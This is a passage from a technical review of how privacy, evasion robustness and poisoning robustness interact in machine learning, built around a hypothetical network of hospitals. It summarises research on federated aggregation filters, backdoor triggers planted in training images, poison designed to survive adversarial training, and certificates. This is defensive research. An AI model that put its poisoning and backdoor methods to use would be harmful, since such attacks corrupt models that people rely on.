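The theorem's combined form would require $\varepsilon$ below about 0.007 for the 100 clinics, although the separate proof of the joint term needs only $\varepsilon<1$. The theorem covers estimating averages, which is simpler than training a deep network, but a method that can't average well under these constraints probably won't train well either.

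The conflict also depends on participants not trusting the server. Hopkins and colleagues showed that, for a trusted party, estimating an average both privately and robustly requires little more than estimating it privately. A trusted server can discard outliers before adding noise, and it only has to add noise once. Without that trust, every participant has to add noise first, and the server must search for attackers among noisy updates.

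### Finding attackers among noisy updates

The joint term for the clinics is negligible if the aggregation rule achieves the limit. But the known guarantees for common rules such as the median have an extra factor of $d$ in that term, which would raise it from 0.0000016 to 1.6, ten times the privacy term.

The median is vulnerable because it is computed separately for each parameter. If the noise makes honest values vary by about 1 in every parameter, attackers can shift each parameter by 0.1 without standing out. Over a million parameters, these shifts add up to a vector of length 100. A server that measured updates along that vector's direction could easily notice the attackers, because the noise makes honest updates vary by only about 1 in any one direction.

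SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging) applies this idea by finding the direction in which updates vary most within each possible group of $n-f$ participants. It then averages the updates from the group whose largest variation is smallest. For strongly convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that training with SMEA matches their lower bound up to a logarithmic factor.

SMEA is far too slow for large systems. Its running time is proportional to $\binom nf d^3$, and there are about 17 trillion ways to leave out 10 of 100 clinics. The first experiments used seven participants and a model with 69 parameters.

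Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, replace the exhaustive search with a filter called CAF. It works as follows:

1. Give every participant a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted average of the updates and the direction in which they vary the most.
3. Reduce each participant's weight in proportion to its squared distance from the average along that direction. The farthest participant's weight drops to zero.
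4. Repeat until the total weight falls below $n-2f$, then return the average from the pass with the smallest maximum variation.

Each pass reduces at least one participant's weight to zero, so CAF needs at most about $2f$ passes. It has the same kind of robustness guarantee as SMEA, up to constants, and the only prior information it requires is an upper limit on the number of attackers.

The exact version of CAF takes time proportional to $f(nd^2+d^3)$, which for the hospital's network is around $10^{19}$ operations per round. The position paper therefore calls this cubic running time a bottleneck. But the version that Allouah and colleagues ran approximates the direction of greatest variation. It takes time proportional to $fnd\log d$, or around $10^{10}$ operations per round, which an ordinary computer can handle.

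### Shufflers and shared secrets

Both the lower bound and the attacks on local DP assume that participants trust nobody. A little trust can make the trade-off much milder. One option is a shuffler, a separate service that collects the reports, removes the senders' names and passes them on in random order. The server then sees all the reports but can't link them to users, so each user needs to add less noise.

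As a rough calculation, suppose 50,000 users answer a yes-or-no question using randomised response at $\varepsilon=2$. Each report is false with probability 12%, which is equivalent to replacing 24% of the answers with coin tosses. After shuffling, the server learns only the total number of 1s, and about 12,000 coin tosses obscure any one user's contribution. This total is about as private as $\varepsilon=0.1$, with $\delta$ at one in a million. But the server corrects for the noise at $\varepsilon=2$, so if 5% of users are attackers who always report 1, they shift the estimate by only 0.06, compared with 0.53 under local DP at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

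Cheu and colleagues recommend shuffling for this reason. If the shuffler colludes with the server, though, users have only the weaker guarantee of $\varepsilon=2$. Shuffling is also less useful for model updates, because a long update may reveal whose data it came from even without a name attached.

Another option, used in CafCor, the training method that uses CAF, needs no third party. Each pair of participants shares a secret random seed, which produces noise that one participant adds to its update and the other subtracts. Secure aggregation does the same, but with so much noise that an individual update looks completely random. CafCor uses only as much noise as DP requires, so the server can still compare updates and filter out attackers. Most of the noise then cancels in the average. Each participant also adds a small amount of independent noise, in case malicious participants give their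 seeds to the server.

When the filter removes a participant, everyone who shared a seed with them is left with noise that doesn't cancel, so the error grows with the number of attackers. The table compares the guarantees for 100 participants. It counts only the privacy noise and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Squared error, 5 attackers | Squared error, 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|
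| Trusted server, no attack | 1 | 1 |
| CafCor | 6 | 11 |
| Local DP, no attack | 100 | 100 |
| CafCor with a trimmed mean instead of CAF | 500 | 1,000 |

In experiments with 100 participants, five of them malicious, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. Training under local DP reached roughly 30% at best. If the malicious participants shared their seeds with the server, CafCor's accuracy fell by 8 points on MNIST and hardly changed on Fashion-MNIST.

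The privacy guarantees in those experiments were very weak, with $\varepsilon$ between 26 and 40, even for protecting a participant's entire dataset, which is harder than protecting one record. The experiments show that CAF can find attackers in moderately noisy updates, but not that it would still work with enough noise to protect a clinic.

CAF also did well in a separate test with a trusted server and $\varepsilon=13.7$ per record. When five of the 15 participants were attackers who trained on mislabelled MNIST images, it kept accuracy at about 90%. The best of the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median reached just above 50%.

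CafCor adds little communication, since one hundred clinics would exchange 4,950 seeds once, before training starts. A clinic that disconnects mid-round would be a bigger problem, because it leaves the same unmatched noise as an attacker whom the filter removes.

### Checking updates under encryption

Cryptography can also enforce some rules without revealing the updates. In a zero-knowledge proof, a participant convinces the server that a hidden value satisfies some condition without revealing anything else about it. Each clinic could prove that the length of its masked update is within an agreed limit. This would stop an attacker from enlarging an update 100-fold, and Naseri and colleagues' results suggest that a tight limit can be very effective. Several attackers could still stay within the limit and push the model in the same direction.

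A clinic can prove directly that its update is within the limit by showing that every entry lies in a permitted range and that the squares of the entries add up to less than the limit. With a million parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, this requires checking 16 million bits and a million multiplications per clinic per round. Allouah and colleagues describe a 2023 system by Gu and colleagues that combines such proofs with secure aggregation. They call its tools computationally intensive and note that Gu and colleagues did not quantify the loss of accuracy.

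Proofs about an update's length don't show that a participant trained honestly or added the right noise. For local DP, Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, in which a device provides evidence that it is running the approved program. Participants and the server have to trust whatever produces that evidence.

The clinics could also compute the median, or another robust rule, entirely on encrypted updates. Encryption schemes handle sums well, which is why secure aggregation is practical. Comparisons take much more computation because they usually have to process encrypted numbers bit by bit. Adding up 100 updates with a million parameters each takes about 99 million additions. Finding the median by comparing every pair of clinics takes about 5 billion comparisons, and Krum needs about as many multiplications to measure the distances between all pairs of updates. Better sorting methods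 need fewer comparisons, but finding the median remains far slower than computing a sum. Allouah and colleagues conclude that this makes robust aggregation under encryption less practical.

Encryption also protects only the inputs. If the clinics ran Krum this way, the output would be a single clinic's model, and the server could partly reconstruct that clinic's data from it. Whatever rule they used, the clinics would still need DP to protect the output.

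Many hospital networks hide the updates and accept the risk of poisoning. Allouah and colleagues' position paper describes networks of 20 to 100 hospitals that combine secure aggregation with DP at an $\varepsilon$ of about 1 to 3, an approach similar to that of Google's Gboard keyboard. It also cites an experiment in which undetected poisoning of 10% of the hospitals reduced a pneumonia classifier's accuracy from 85% to below chance. Given the paper's errors about the earlier backdoor experiment, hospitals should check that figure at its source.

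## Whether resistance to evasion helps or harms resistance to poisoning

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore small changes to an image, so a hospital might use it to defend against altered X-rays. Experiments seem to conflict on whether it also protects against poisoned training data, such as X-rays that a technician has tampered with. It almost completely removes the effect of some kinds of poison, but it can make a backdoor much easier to plant.

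### Backdoors in robust networks

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained networks on poisoned data with and without adversarial training. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet-32 for CIFAR-10 and a pretrained ResNet-50 for ImageNet. To poison the data, they put a sticker in the corner of 5% of the training images, all from the class they wanted the network to predict, and left the labels unchanged. The sticker measured 3 × 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 × 21 on ImageNet.

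| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under evasion attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The attack also needed fewer poisoned images against robust networks. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, it succeeded 15% of the time after ordinary training and 89% of the time after adversarial training. With the sticker shrunk to a single pixel and 5% of the images poisoned, the success rates were 31% and 70%, respectively.

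Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features that robust networks use. Adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint patterns and more on large, stable ones, and a sticker that always appears with the same class is a very stable pattern. In the meta-review published with the paper, NeurIPS (2020) considered this a clearer way to state the finding than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness.

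The unchanged labels probably matter too. Suppose the technician marks only X-rays that really are healthy. An ordinary classifier can already recognise most of them from faint patterns, so it gains little by learning the mark. Adversarial training makes these patterns unreliable, so the classifier makes more errors that it can correct by learning the mark.

Some of the results don't fit a simple trade-off between evasion robustness and backdoor resistance. On CIFAR-10, adding layers designed to remove noise from a network's internal features raised backdoor success to 99.6% but gave the network no evasion robustness. On MNIST, the same layers combined with adversarial training gave 90.6% accuracy under evasion attack and only 20.8% backdoor success, close to the ordinary network's 17.2%.

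Weng and colleagues also tested two filters that use a network's internal features to detect poisoned images. When 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned, the filters detected about 10% of the poison in the adversarially trained networks. One class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so picking images from the target class at random would do about as well. The filters detected 24% and 100% of the poison in ordinary networks, but those poisoned images had wrong labels, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

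Removing a backdoor after training worked much better. The tested method searches for a possible trigger pattern, adds it to images from every class and retrains the network on them with correct labels. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this cut the sticker's success rate from 99.9% to 0%. A hospital that needs evasion robustness could use this method as a final check, although an attacker might design a trigger that the search misses.

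### Poison that adversarial training removes

A different kind of attacker changes every training image slightly and keeps the correct labels, hoping to ruin the classifier's accuracy on clean images. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that adversarial training limits this damage. Let $D$ be the original data and $\hat D$ the poisoned data, in which no image has moved by more than $a$. For any classifier $f$,

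$$\text{error of } f \text{ on } D\;\le\;\text{worst-case error of } f \text{ on } \hat D \text{ under perturbations up to } a .$$

The theorem holds because each original image lies within $a$ of its poisoned version, so the worst-case error within that distance of the poisoned version is at least as high as the error on the original. Adversarial training on the poisoned data reduces this worst-case error and therefore limits the error on clean data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will make the worst-case error small, and it doesn't apply if the attacker's changes exceed the training budget.

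Tao and colleagues tested six such attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, allowing changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The table shows clean test accuracy for three of them.

| Change to the training images | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Perturbed to resemble another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
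| Perturbed to make the right class more obvious | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
| Same random pattern on every image of a class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |

With ordinary training, the random patterns left the network no more accurate than guessing, because it learned the patterns and ignored the objects. With adversarial training, the network was nearly as accurate as it would have been if adversarially trained on clean data. On clean data, however, adversarial training is nine points less accurate than ordinary training.

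Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, studied attacks that make a network misclassify one chosen test image. The attacker changes 1% of the training images by up to 16/255 per pixel, so that the network's internal features for them surround or match those of the target image. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the model's owner retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-18. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials without a defence and in one of 20 with ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, but this training reduced clean accuracy from 92.0% to 77.8%.

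Their own defence simulates poisoning instead of evasion:

1. It splits each training batch at random into simulated poison and simulated targets.
2. It perturbs the poison images to push the network towards wrong labels for the targets.
3. It trains on both groups with the labels they had before the split.

This cut the attack's successes to two in 20, with 88.6% clean accuracy. When they trained a whole network from scratch against another attack, successes fell from 18 in 20 to none, though with only 20 trials, a true success rate of 10% is still plausible. Two filters stopped the last-layer attack completely and left accuracy at 91% to 92%, so a hospital worried only about this attack would do better to filter its data.

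Geiping and colleagues had less success with visible triggers. They put a 4 × 4 patch, either a noisy checkerboard or a small logo, on 5% of the training images. The best version of their defence pasted patches from other images during training. It cut backdoor success from 70% to 26% for the checkerboard and from 80% to 26% for the logo, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Training on random noise patches cut backdoor success to 30% for the checkerboard but only to 66% for the logo, so the defence depended on guessing roughly what the trigger would look like.

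### The size and shape of the trigger

The two sets of findings are compatible because the attackers add different kinds of patterns to the training data. Standard adversarial training simulates changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, a range that includes the faint patterns used by Tao and colleagues. A black-and-white sticker changes a few pixels by far more, so it survives every perturbation simulated in training, and the network can treat it as a reliable feature.

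Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied both the trigger and the perturbations used in training. The triggers included a 3 × 3 sticker and a faint picture blended over the whole image. They trained some networks against small shifts in the positions of pixels instead of changes to their values. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

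| Trigger | Perturbations used in training | Clean accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Pixel values, up to 12/255 | About 80% | 100% |
| Sticker | Pixel values, up to 16/255 | About 70% | Close to 0% |
| Sticker | Pixel positions | About 85% | Close to 0% |
| Faint picture | Pixel values, up to 4/255 | 87% | 5% |

For the sticker, backdoor success increased with the training budget up to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues had found, and then collapsed. Shifting pixels distorts the sticker's small checkerboard pattern, so training against such shifts removed this backdoor with less of a trade-off. After the same training, the backdoor that used the faint picture still succeeded about 80% of the time.

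A defender won't know which trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of perturbation. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average backdoor success fell from 97% to 2%, and clean accuracy fell from 94% to 82%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 56%, and one trigger, a faint random pattern, still worked 23% of the time. They limited pixel changes to only 2/255 and did not report accuracy under evasion attack, so their results don't show that the method protects against both threats. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also seeks a joint defence.

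The visible size of the trigger matters less than what appears during training. In a hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned training images contain only small perturbations, and the attacker adds a visible patch when the model is in use. Geiping and colleagues' defence cut this attack's success from 56% to 25%, or to 3% when it simulated a stronger attack during training.

### Why a survey calls the defences aligned

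In their survey of how defences interact, Duddu and colleagues class evasion robustness and poisoning robustness as aligned. They reason that both kinds of defence suppress outliers, and they cite two studies from 2023. In one, Xin and colleagues modified adversarial training to help models cope better with data from new sources, and Duddu and colleagues count resistance to poisoning as an example of this ability. In the other, Hu and colleagues optimised a defence against evasion and poisoning together.

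Both studies designed a method for the combination, so they support the claim that a developer can build a joint defence, but not that ordinary adversarial training reduces the risk of backdoors. Under the survey's definition, two defences are aligned if neither affects the risk that the other addresses, or if one reduces it. Weng and colleagues' results meet neither condition, and the survey doesn't cite them for this pair. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), which cites several later experiments, still summarises the general finding as a trade-off between evasion robustness and resistance to backdoors. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this summary is also too broad.

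The survey also states that adversarial training suppresses backdoor watermarks, which are backdoors that owners plant in their models so that stolen copies can be traced. It cites *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* by Szyller and Asokan (2022), who expected this result but did not find it. Their watermark was a set of 100 images from an unrelated dataset with random labels. After adversarial training, the networks still gave 97% to 99% of these images the planted labels.

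The watermark reduced accuracy under evasion attack from 95% to 88% on MNIST, from 69% to 51% on Fashion-MNIST and from 82% to 65% on CIFAR-10. An attacker who planted similar images could weaken a hospital's protection against altered X-rays, even if the planted images were unrelated to X-rays.

Szyller and Asokan also tested "radioactive data", a watermark made of small perturbations to 10% of the training images. The owner detects it by measuring the difference in the model's error between marked and unmarked versions of an image. Adversarial training reduced this difference from between 0.19 and 0.28 to almost zero. As with poison, adversarial training removed the watermark made of small perturbations but not the one made of unrelated images.

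These experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and mostly used small image networks, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The hospital would need to test its own classifier with several triggers, including visible ones.

### Extra training data as a way in

The RobustBench comparison showed that robust training benefits greatly from extra data. Tao and colleagues found that adding clean images to poisoned SVHN data improved accuracy on ordinary images and under evasion attack. They recommend combining extra clean data with adversarial training.

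Suppose the hospital adds 500,000 X-rays from the internet to its own 50,000. If the technician had poisoned 500 of the original images, the poisoned share of the data would fall from 1% to 0.09%. But if someone else had poisoned 1% of the internet images, the hospital would also import 5,000 poisoned images, bringing the share back to 1%. At about that level, the sticker succeeded 89% of the time against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

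If the internet images have no labels, the hospital could label them with a classifier trained on its own data. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant a tumour image labelled "healthy". However, the attacker can still put the mark on healthy X-rays, which the hospital's classifier would label correctly. Adversarial training made this kind of attack more effective in Weng and colleagues' experiments.

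Generated images can have the same problem, because the generator may reproduce a mark that appears often enough in its training images. The hospital would have to check the generator's training data as well as its output.

Voting can't protect against 5,000 poisoned images either. The hospital could split its 550,000 images among 550 models, 1,000 to each, but even a unanimous vote would tolerate only 274 poisoned images.

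### Poison designed for robust training

Gao and colleagues tried to design poison that would withstand adversarial training. They perturbed 1% of the training images and refined the poison by repeatedly retraining a substitute network with adversarial training. Against ordinary training, this kind of attack succeeded up to 49% of the time. Against adversarial training at 8/255, its success rate never exceeded 3%, even when the poison could change each pixel by up to 16/255. They suspect that the optimisation problem was too hard to solve well, so a better method might succeed.

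An attacker could also try to weaken evasion robustness without planting a backdoor. Tao and colleagues use a variant of the earlier artificial problem to explain their defence, and the same variant shows how this attack could work. For a label $y=\pm1$, one strong feature has mean $y$ and each of $d$ weak features has mean $\eta y$, all with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. In this example, $\eta=0.01$, $d=20{,}000$, and both the poisoner and the evasion attacker can change each feature by 0.02.

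With clean data, the best robust linear classifier again ignores the weak features. The poisoner raises the weak features' mean from 0.01 to 0.03 in the direction of the correct label. A perturbation of 0.02 no longer reverses their mean in the training data, so the adversarially trained classifier uses them. In new images the mean is still 0.01, so the evasion attacker can reverse it.

| Training data for the robust classifier | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under evasion attack |
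|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 84% |
| Poisoned | 96% | 27% |

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (2022) studies poisoning that would seem to improve a hospital's classifier if the hospital tested it only on clean images.

A larger training budget prevents it. If poison moved the training images by at most $a$ and the evasion attacker can move new ones by at most $r$, extending Tao and colleagues' argument gives

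$$\text{worst-case error on } D \text{ at budget } r\;\le\;\text{worst-case error on } \hat D \text{ at budget } a+r .$$

In the example, training against changes of 0.04 makes the classifier ignore the weak features again. For images, if both attackers can change each pixel by 8/255, the hospital would have to train at 16/255. Gao and colleagues' network reached only about 70% clean accuracy at that budget.

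### Certificates against both attacks

Randomised smoothing certifies the predictions of a trained classifier, regardless of its training data. If poisoned data has trained the classifier to label marked X-rays "healthy", smoothing may certify that label with a large radius. Weng and colleagues saw the same problem in a network certified by a verifiable defence, the type that Song and colleagues tested for leakage. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, an attack triggered by a sticker succeeded 100% of the time against the certified network and 82% of the time against an ordinary one.

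The partition-and-vote certificate has the opposite weakness. It limits the effect of poisoned training data, but someone who alters an image may fool all the models at once. Having both certificates for the same image doesn't guarantee protection against a combined attack, because each holds only if the other attack doesn't happen.

The hospital could get a joint certificate by training 50 models on separate parts of the data and certifying each model's answer against evasion. Let $c$ be the number of models whose vote for the winning class is certified at radius $r$. Inserting $k$ poisoned images can change at most $k$ models, so the overall answer holds against both attacks together if

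$$c-k>25 .$$

In the earlier example, 38 of the 50 models vote "tumour", so the answer withstands 12 poisoned images. If 32 of those votes are certified at $r$, the answer withstands only six poisoned images when an attacker can also alter the X-ray. Smoothing certificates have a small chance of error, so the hospital must also allow for errors across all 50 models.

The accuracy that remains depends on how many test images each model can certify. Weng and colleagues' certified network, trained on the whole of CIFAR-10 with 0.5% poisoned, had a certified accuracy of about 26%. If each of 50 models did as well, each image would get an average of 13 correct certified votes. Certifying the correct answer against evasion alone takes 26 votes, so at most half of the images could be certified. The same calculation gives a ceiling for larger amounts of poison.

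| Poisoned images | Certified votes needed | Highest possible joint certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 50% |
| 5 | 31 | 42% |
| 10 | 36 | 36% |
| 20 | 46 | 28% |
| 24 | 50 | 26% |

The real figures would probably be much lower, because each model would learn from only 1,000 images, and the certified votes would have to fall on exactly the right images to reach these ceilings. The ceilings are higher for easier tasks. On MNIST, the certified network reached 84%, so even a requirement of 50 certified votes would allow a joint accuracy of up to 84%, if models trained on a fiftieth of the data could match that network.

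## Combining all three protections in one system

A joint certificate can cover both evasion and poisoning, but it greatly reduces accuracy and does not protect patients' privacy. A hospital that also wants privacy will often hear that no design can maximise all three protections.

In the invented comparison of five classifiers, design B leaked the least, C best withstood small perturbations and D best resisted the backdoor. None led on all three measures, so the warning holds for that list. But a hospital that could accept 3% of members being identified, 45% accuracy under perturbation and a 40% backdoor success rate could choose D. Even a system that leads on no measure can be good enough. Someone might also build a sixth design that beats these five on every measure.

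### Proven limits and limits of current methods

Ruling out that sixth design would take a theorem. The lower bound for federated learning has the usual form: for every algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet, there is some data on which the error is at least a certain size. However, the hospital's data may be easier than the worst case, and the bound applies only to its own threat model.

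An experiment shows how much particular methods lost on particular datasets. The finding becomes more credible when others repeat it. Li and colleagues, for example, used a stronger attack to confirm that adversarial training exposes training records. Even when a finding has been repeated, a better method could still avoid such losses.

People can easily mistake a weak method for a fundamental limit. For the 100 clinics, the known guarantee for the median allows the extra error from combining privacy and poisoning robustness to be a million times higher than the lower bound. Most of that allowed error comes from the choice of aggregation rule, but someone who knew only the median might conclude that the two protections were incompatible.

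A proven limit on combining two protections also applies to any system that adds a third. But even if every pair of protections is compatible, all three together may not be. For example, if each protection lowers accuracy by two points and a hospital can tolerate a loss of five, it can use any two protections but not all three.

In the US standards institute's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that "it may not be possible to simultaneously maximize the performance of an AI system" on the attributes they discuss. In their examples, accuracy trades off against both evasion robustness and fairness, explainability against evasion robustness, and privacy against fairness. The passage does not mention poisoning, and they call the full description of these trade-offs an open research problem. Elsewhere they cite theoretical limits, such as a proof that detecting adversarial examples is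 as hard as classifying them robustly, but these do not establish a three-way limit among privacy, evasion robustness and poisoning robustness.

### The argument about large models

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, make a stronger claim, that large models cannot be highly accurate while also being private and resistant to tampering. Their argument runs as follows:

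1. The most accurate models need more data than verified sources can supply. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and all books together about 10 trillion, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce about 1,000 trillion in a decade. Developers therefore use what people write online, which may be private, malicious or both.
2. Accurate models memorise much of this data, which takes a very large number of parameters.
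3. Honest users disagree. Asked to complete "the greatest tennis player of all time is", they give different names, so a malicious contribution can pass for an ordinary difference of opinion.
4. Training repeatedly estimates an average of gradients from users' data. Estimating an average privately and despite poisoning has a minimum error that gets worse with more parameters and more disagreement, so training a secure model should be at least as hard.

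Small personal datasets make users' gradients seem to disagree more than they do. If each of $d$ gradient coordinates has standard deviation $\sigma$ across a user's records, the average over $m$ records typically lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d/m}$ from that user's true average. With a million parameters, 500 records and $\sigma=1$, this distance is about 45, even if all users have the same tastes.

The argument is weakest in the step from averages to training. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say only that secure training is "very unlikely" to be easier than secure averaging. A rigorous version of the step does exist. The average of the records $z$ is the $\theta$ that minimises the total of $\|\theta-z\|^2$, so computing an average is itself a training problem. No method can therefore beat the limits for averages on every training problem, though one might still beat them on a particular problem, such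 as training on X-rays.

The other premises hold for only some systems. If the hospital trains only a 4,000-parameter last layer on top of public features, instead of a million parameters, the privacy term in the federated lower bound becomes 250 times smaller. If it can verify who contributed the data and how, the malicious fraction may be close to zero, in which case the bound's other two terms would nearly vanish.

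El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that different people usually give the same image the same label, and that larger models seem to improve accuracy little in image classification. Much of their argument therefore does not apply to the hospital's classifier, although clinics still differ in their scanners and patients. The argument from memorisation is not conclusive either, because in Feldman's ten-class example the unavoidable loss of accuracy from privacy disappeared at an $\varepsilon$ of 3.

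The argument is strongest for a model trained from scratch on text from anonymous users. Even there, it shows only that a secure model's error cannot be made arbitrarily small. The unavoidable error could be tiny or ruinous. Resistance to tampering here means resistance to poisoning, so the argument does not cover evasion.

The position paper by Allouah and colleagues describes another three-way conflict, among privacy, poisoning robustness and efficiency. They attribute it to worst-case threat models and argue that weaker assumptions, such as a trusted shuffler, allow better trade-offs. Their diagram shows four kinds of deployed system, each giving up one of the three properties, but they positioned the systems by judgement. Neither paper proves a limit on privacy, evasion robustness and poisoning robustness together.

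### Why two protections conflict

Without such a theorem, a hospital has to ask whether the particular protections it wants will interfere with each other. Cresswell collected harmful interactions for every pair of five desirable properties, including privacy and evasion robustness. He deliberately looked for harmful cases, so his review shows that conflicts exist but not how common they are.

Szyller and Asokan offer testable explanations. They combined methods for proving ownership of a model or dataset with DP-SGD, as well as with adversarial training. Their watermark of 100 unrelated images works only if the network memorises arbitrary labels, which DP-SGD prevents. At $\varepsilon=3$, the share of these images that received the planted label fell from 97% to 36% on MNIST and from 97% to 12% on CIFAR-10.

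The marks that radioactive data adds to images survived DP-SGD but not adversarial training. The marked images all push the network in a similar direction, so together they can have a large effect even when DP-SGD limits the effect of each one. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, several poisoned records overcame clipping in the same way.

Duddu and colleagues reduce such explanations to two causes of conflict. The earlier protection may rely on a weakness that the later one removes, as when an owner plants a backdoor as a watermark and then applies a defence against backdoors. Or the later protection may overwrite changes that the earlier one made. From these causes they build a rule, DEF\CON, for predicting whether someone can combine two existing protections without modifying either:

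1. Check whether both act at the same stage, which can be before, during or after training.
2. If they do, check whether the one applied second changes the whole model or dataset. If so, predict a conflict. If it changes only some records or outputs, or nothing at all, predict that they are compatible.
3. If the stages differ, check whether the earlier protection relies on a weakness such as a backdoor. If it doesn't, predict that they are compatible.
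4. If it does, predict a conflict when the later protection removes that weakness, and compatibility otherwise.

For three or more protections, the rule checks the pairs and tries different orders for protections that act at the same stage.

### The rule applied to a filter, adversarial training and DP-SGD

Suppose the hospital filters its X-rays for poison and then wants to use both adversarial training and DP-SGD. The table below lists the rule's predictions, and the last column compares them with earlier results.

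| Pair | Reasoning | Prediction | Earlier evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then adversarial training | Different stages, and the filter relies on no weakness | Compatible | Two filters that used an adversarially trained network's features found only about 10% of the poison |
| Filter, then DP-SGD | Same | Compatible | A filter that compares records can weaken $\varepsilon=1$ to $\varepsilon=11$ |
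| Adversarial training and DP-SGD, in either order | Same stage, and the second changes the whole model | Conflict | With pretrained features and $\varepsilon=2$, joint training kept 53.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 67.0% without privacy |

One predicted conflict is enough for the rule to reject the whole combination. All three predictions need qualification, though.

The predicted conflict would arise if the hospital finished adversarial training and then started DP-SGD, which could undo the effects of the earlier training. Joint training avoids this by applying both protections in every step. Duddu and colleagues' survey includes several such methods, but DEF\CON leaves them out because they modify the original protections.

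On combining the filter with DP-SGD, Duddu and colleagues state that changing the training data before private training uses no privacy budget. This is true if the change to each record depends only on that record, but it is not true of the filter in the table.

Duddu and colleagues tested none of these predictions. They excluded poison filters because earlier work had found them easy to defeat. They also excluded pairs of defenses that both act during training, which they left for future work.

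### What DEF\CON's accuracy measures

DEF\CON's reported balanced accuracy is 90% on eight combinations from earlier papers and 86% on 30 new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicts that the rule identifies correctly.

| Test | Compatible pairs recognised | Conflicts recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight known combinations | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
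| 30 new ones, standard settings | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new ones, after tuning | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

The 90% partly reflects how well the rule fits results that were already known, because Duddu and colleagues refined it using earlier work, including the papers behind these eight combinations. The new combinations are a better test, but all five conflicts correctly predicted there using the rule pair a backdoor watermark with a method for removing backdoors, and most practitioners would probably have expected those conflicts.

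Only one of the 30 pairs contains two of the three protections the hospital wants, and the rule gave the wrong result for that pair. Duddu and colleagues applied adversarial training and then pruned the network by removing parameters that seemed to support a backdoor. They used Fashion-MNIST and UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the network had to sort by age.

| Protection | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under evasion attack | Fashion-MNIST, backdoor success | UTKFace, accuracy under evasion attack | UTKFace, backdoor success |
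|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 77% | not reported | 37% | not reported |
| Pruning | not reported | 66% | not reported | 9% |
| Both | 46% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

On UTKFace, pruning removed both the backdoor and all of the evasion robustness, and tuning did not help. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the same parameters support both. A hospital that prunes its network, or retrains it on a reconstructed trigger as Weng and colleagues did, should measure evasion robustness again afterwards.

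In these tests, a combination counted as effective if each protection worked about as well as it did alone on every dataset tested. A combination can therefore pass even if one of its protections works poorly alone. On UTKFace, one poisoning defence used alone left the backdoor with a 57% success rate. Combined with an ownership check, it left a 56% success rate, and the pair counted as effective. Szyller and Asokan likewise counted a combination as ineffective only if it lost more than a set amount, such as ten percentage points of accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 network with DP-SGD and radioactive data passed with 35% accuracy because DP-SGD alone had already reduced accuracy to 38%.

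Duddu and colleagues measured the success of DP-SGD by the calculated $\varepsilon$. That number depends on the training settings, so it would stay the same even if a filter or a programming error leaked information about patients.

They also measured six combinations of three protections. One combined adversarial training with explanations of the model's answers and a watermark that alters some of those answers. Under evasion attack, its accuracy was 79% on Fashion-MNIST and 39% on UTKFace. Three others included a poisoning defence. None of the six used DP-SGD, and none had more than one of the hospital's three protections, so the results provide little evidence about combining privacy, evasion robustness and poisoning robustness.

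### Better designs move the front

Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find settings that work for two protections together does not prove the protections incompatible. Their search may have missed such a setting, and showing a fundamental conflict would require a theoretical analysis.

In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, standard adversarial training increased the share of training-set members caught by 15.6 percentage points, while TRADES with AWP increased it by only 4.2 points and was more robust. An experiment that included only standard adversarial training would have overstated how much privacy has to be given up for this level of robustness.

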